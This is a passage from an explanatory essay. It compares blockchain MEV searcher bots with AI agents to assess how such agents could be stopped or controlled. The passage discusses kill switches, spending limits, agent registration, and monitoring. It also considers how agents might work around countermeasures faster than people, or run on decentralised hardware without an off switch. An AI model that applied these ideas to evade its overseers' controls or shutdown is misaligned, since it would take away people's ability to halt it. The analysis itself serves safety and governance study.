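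Marino and Juels acknowledge several weaknesses in this argument. Exchanges can identify customers who convert crypto to ordinary money, issuers can freeze dollar tokens, and some contracts can be shut down. Operators of several chains have also frozen stolen funds or halted the whole chain. But these powers are slow, and an agent could learn to avoid the companies that have them. Marino and Juels therefore recommend spending limits, human approval for unusual payments, and kill switches in contracts that agents create.

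Other researchers study agents as participants in the MEV market. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that an agent that trades often will steadily lose money if its designers treat MEV as a rare problem. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (2026) models agents as both searchers and victims. It assumes that their decisions follow almost mechanically from public data, so a hostile bot can predict them. An agent could protect itself by acting somewhat randomly, at the cost of some profit. Being predictable is already a risk for simpler traders, such as the three wallets that a bot on Base sandwiched.

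### Goals and adaptability

A searcher bot has a narrow goal, and its owner can write much of it into the code, as with the profit check in the arbitrage example. An AI agent usually works from instructions in ordinary language, which leave far more room for a harmful interpretation. For example, an owner who tells an agent to "increase my holdings" hasn't specified which methods it may use.

But narrow goals didn't prevent harm. The bots that liquidated 34 Aave accounts in March 2026 did what their owners intended and still took money from borrowers because of a false price. The jaredfromsubway bot also had a clear goal, yet it committed over a million dollars to an opportunity worth very little. Searcher bots are therefore good evidence that software can cause harm without bad intentions, but much weaker evidence about agents that pursue goals their owners didn't choose.

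AI agents might also adapt faster than the history of searcher bots suggests. A bot's contract normally follows its code until somebody replaces it, and most of the adaptation in this market came from owners. When Solana's stake pools penalised validators linked to sandwich attacks, owners switched to sandwiches spread over several blocks. An AI agent might find such a workaround itself within hours, while the people trying to stop it were still checking whether their first measure had worked.

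The system built by Wen and colleagues is an early step in this direction. It adapts a bot when a person gives it a task, and its methods sometimes fail on a new exchange. In one case, it missed the best trade because it used a search that works when profit has a single peak, while profit on that exchange can have several.

### Records, reversals and identity

Researchers could reconstruct much of this history because every completed trade is public, but they often couldn't see losing bids, private refunds or the half of a CEX-DEX trade that takes place on a centralized exchange. Agents that negotiate through private messages would leave even less for outsiders to study, although the companies that run them could keep detailed logs. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed digital credentials that record an agent's past conduct, along with AI systems that monitor other agents.

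A failed arbitrage costs a searcher bot only the fee, because the transaction is atomic. An agent that books a flight or sends a confidential file has no such protection. But a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, while a completed blockchain transfer is usually final. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to give someone $100 in crypto and instead sent tokens worth $450,000.

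Identity matters more for stopping a particular agent. The owner of a refused bot can create a new address for almost nothing, and Ethereum doesn't require owners to identify themselves. Many AI agents work through accounts with an AI company, a bank or an online shop, and these companies can close the accounts. Tomašev and colleagues discuss going further by requiring agents to register and banning transactions with those that don't.

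Registration would help only if it were hard to avoid. One identity system they describe lets anyone create a disposable identity from a cryptographic key, without asking a central authority. That would suit a short task, but a banned agent could easily return under a new identity, just as a bot can with a new Ethereum address.

### Competing for a place on one ledger

Builders and sequencers have power over searcher bots because every trade needs a place in the chain's single order of transactions. Most AI agents wouldn't need a shared ledger. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation, and one pays the other to give way. They have to deal with each other and with whoever takes the bookings, but not with every other agent. No equivalent of a block builder could therefore stop all AI agents. Each website could still refuse them, and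 unlike a block builder, it wouldn't have to worry that a competitor would include the same transaction in the next block.

### The best case for the precedent

The strongest argument for comparing AI agents with searcher bots is that the bots' activity continued regardless of how intelligent they were. When a bot disappeared, the price gap stayed open and another bot exploited it. When Beaverbuild gave up its own builder, much of its valuable business moved to Titan. AI agents, whether very simple or very capable, could replace one another in the same way as long as the reward remained available.

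The precedent of MEV bots is most useful for markets in which many agents compete for the same prize. It would apply, for example, to agents that buy concert tickets for resale, because if a ticket site blocked one of them, the others would buy the tickets. It wouldn't apply to an agent that answers one company's customer emails, because nobody else would have a reason to take over if the company switched it off.

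Searcher bots also provide years of evidence from a real market with anonymous owners, large sums of money and repeated attempts to intervene. These conditions would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory experiment with AI agents.

### The best case against it

The strongest objection to the comparison is that most AI agents need a model while they are working. Searcher bots kept trading during AI outages because their code was already finished. An agent that relies on a company's model at every step stops when that model becomes unavailable, unless it can switch to another. If thousands of agents used the same model, the company could halt all of them at once without interrupting ordinary users. No builder on Ethereum has that much power over searcher bots.

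Critics can also argue that the difficulty of stopping bots on Ethereum may have more to do with Ethereum than with trading software in general. Ethereum's designers deliberately avoided giving one party control, and many of its developers chose to make MEV extraction fairer rather than try to end it. On chains with a single sequencer, by contrast, the operator could filter out arbitrage whenever it wanted.

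These objections are persuasive for agents that depend on one company's model and accounts, but much weaker for an agent that runs an open-weight model and holds its own cryptocurrency, because no AI company or bank could cut it off. Its owner could normally still switch it off, as with a searcher bot. But Marino and Juels point to projects that run agents on decentralised networks of sealed computers. If such an agent were designed without an off switch, it would be harder to stop than any of the bots.
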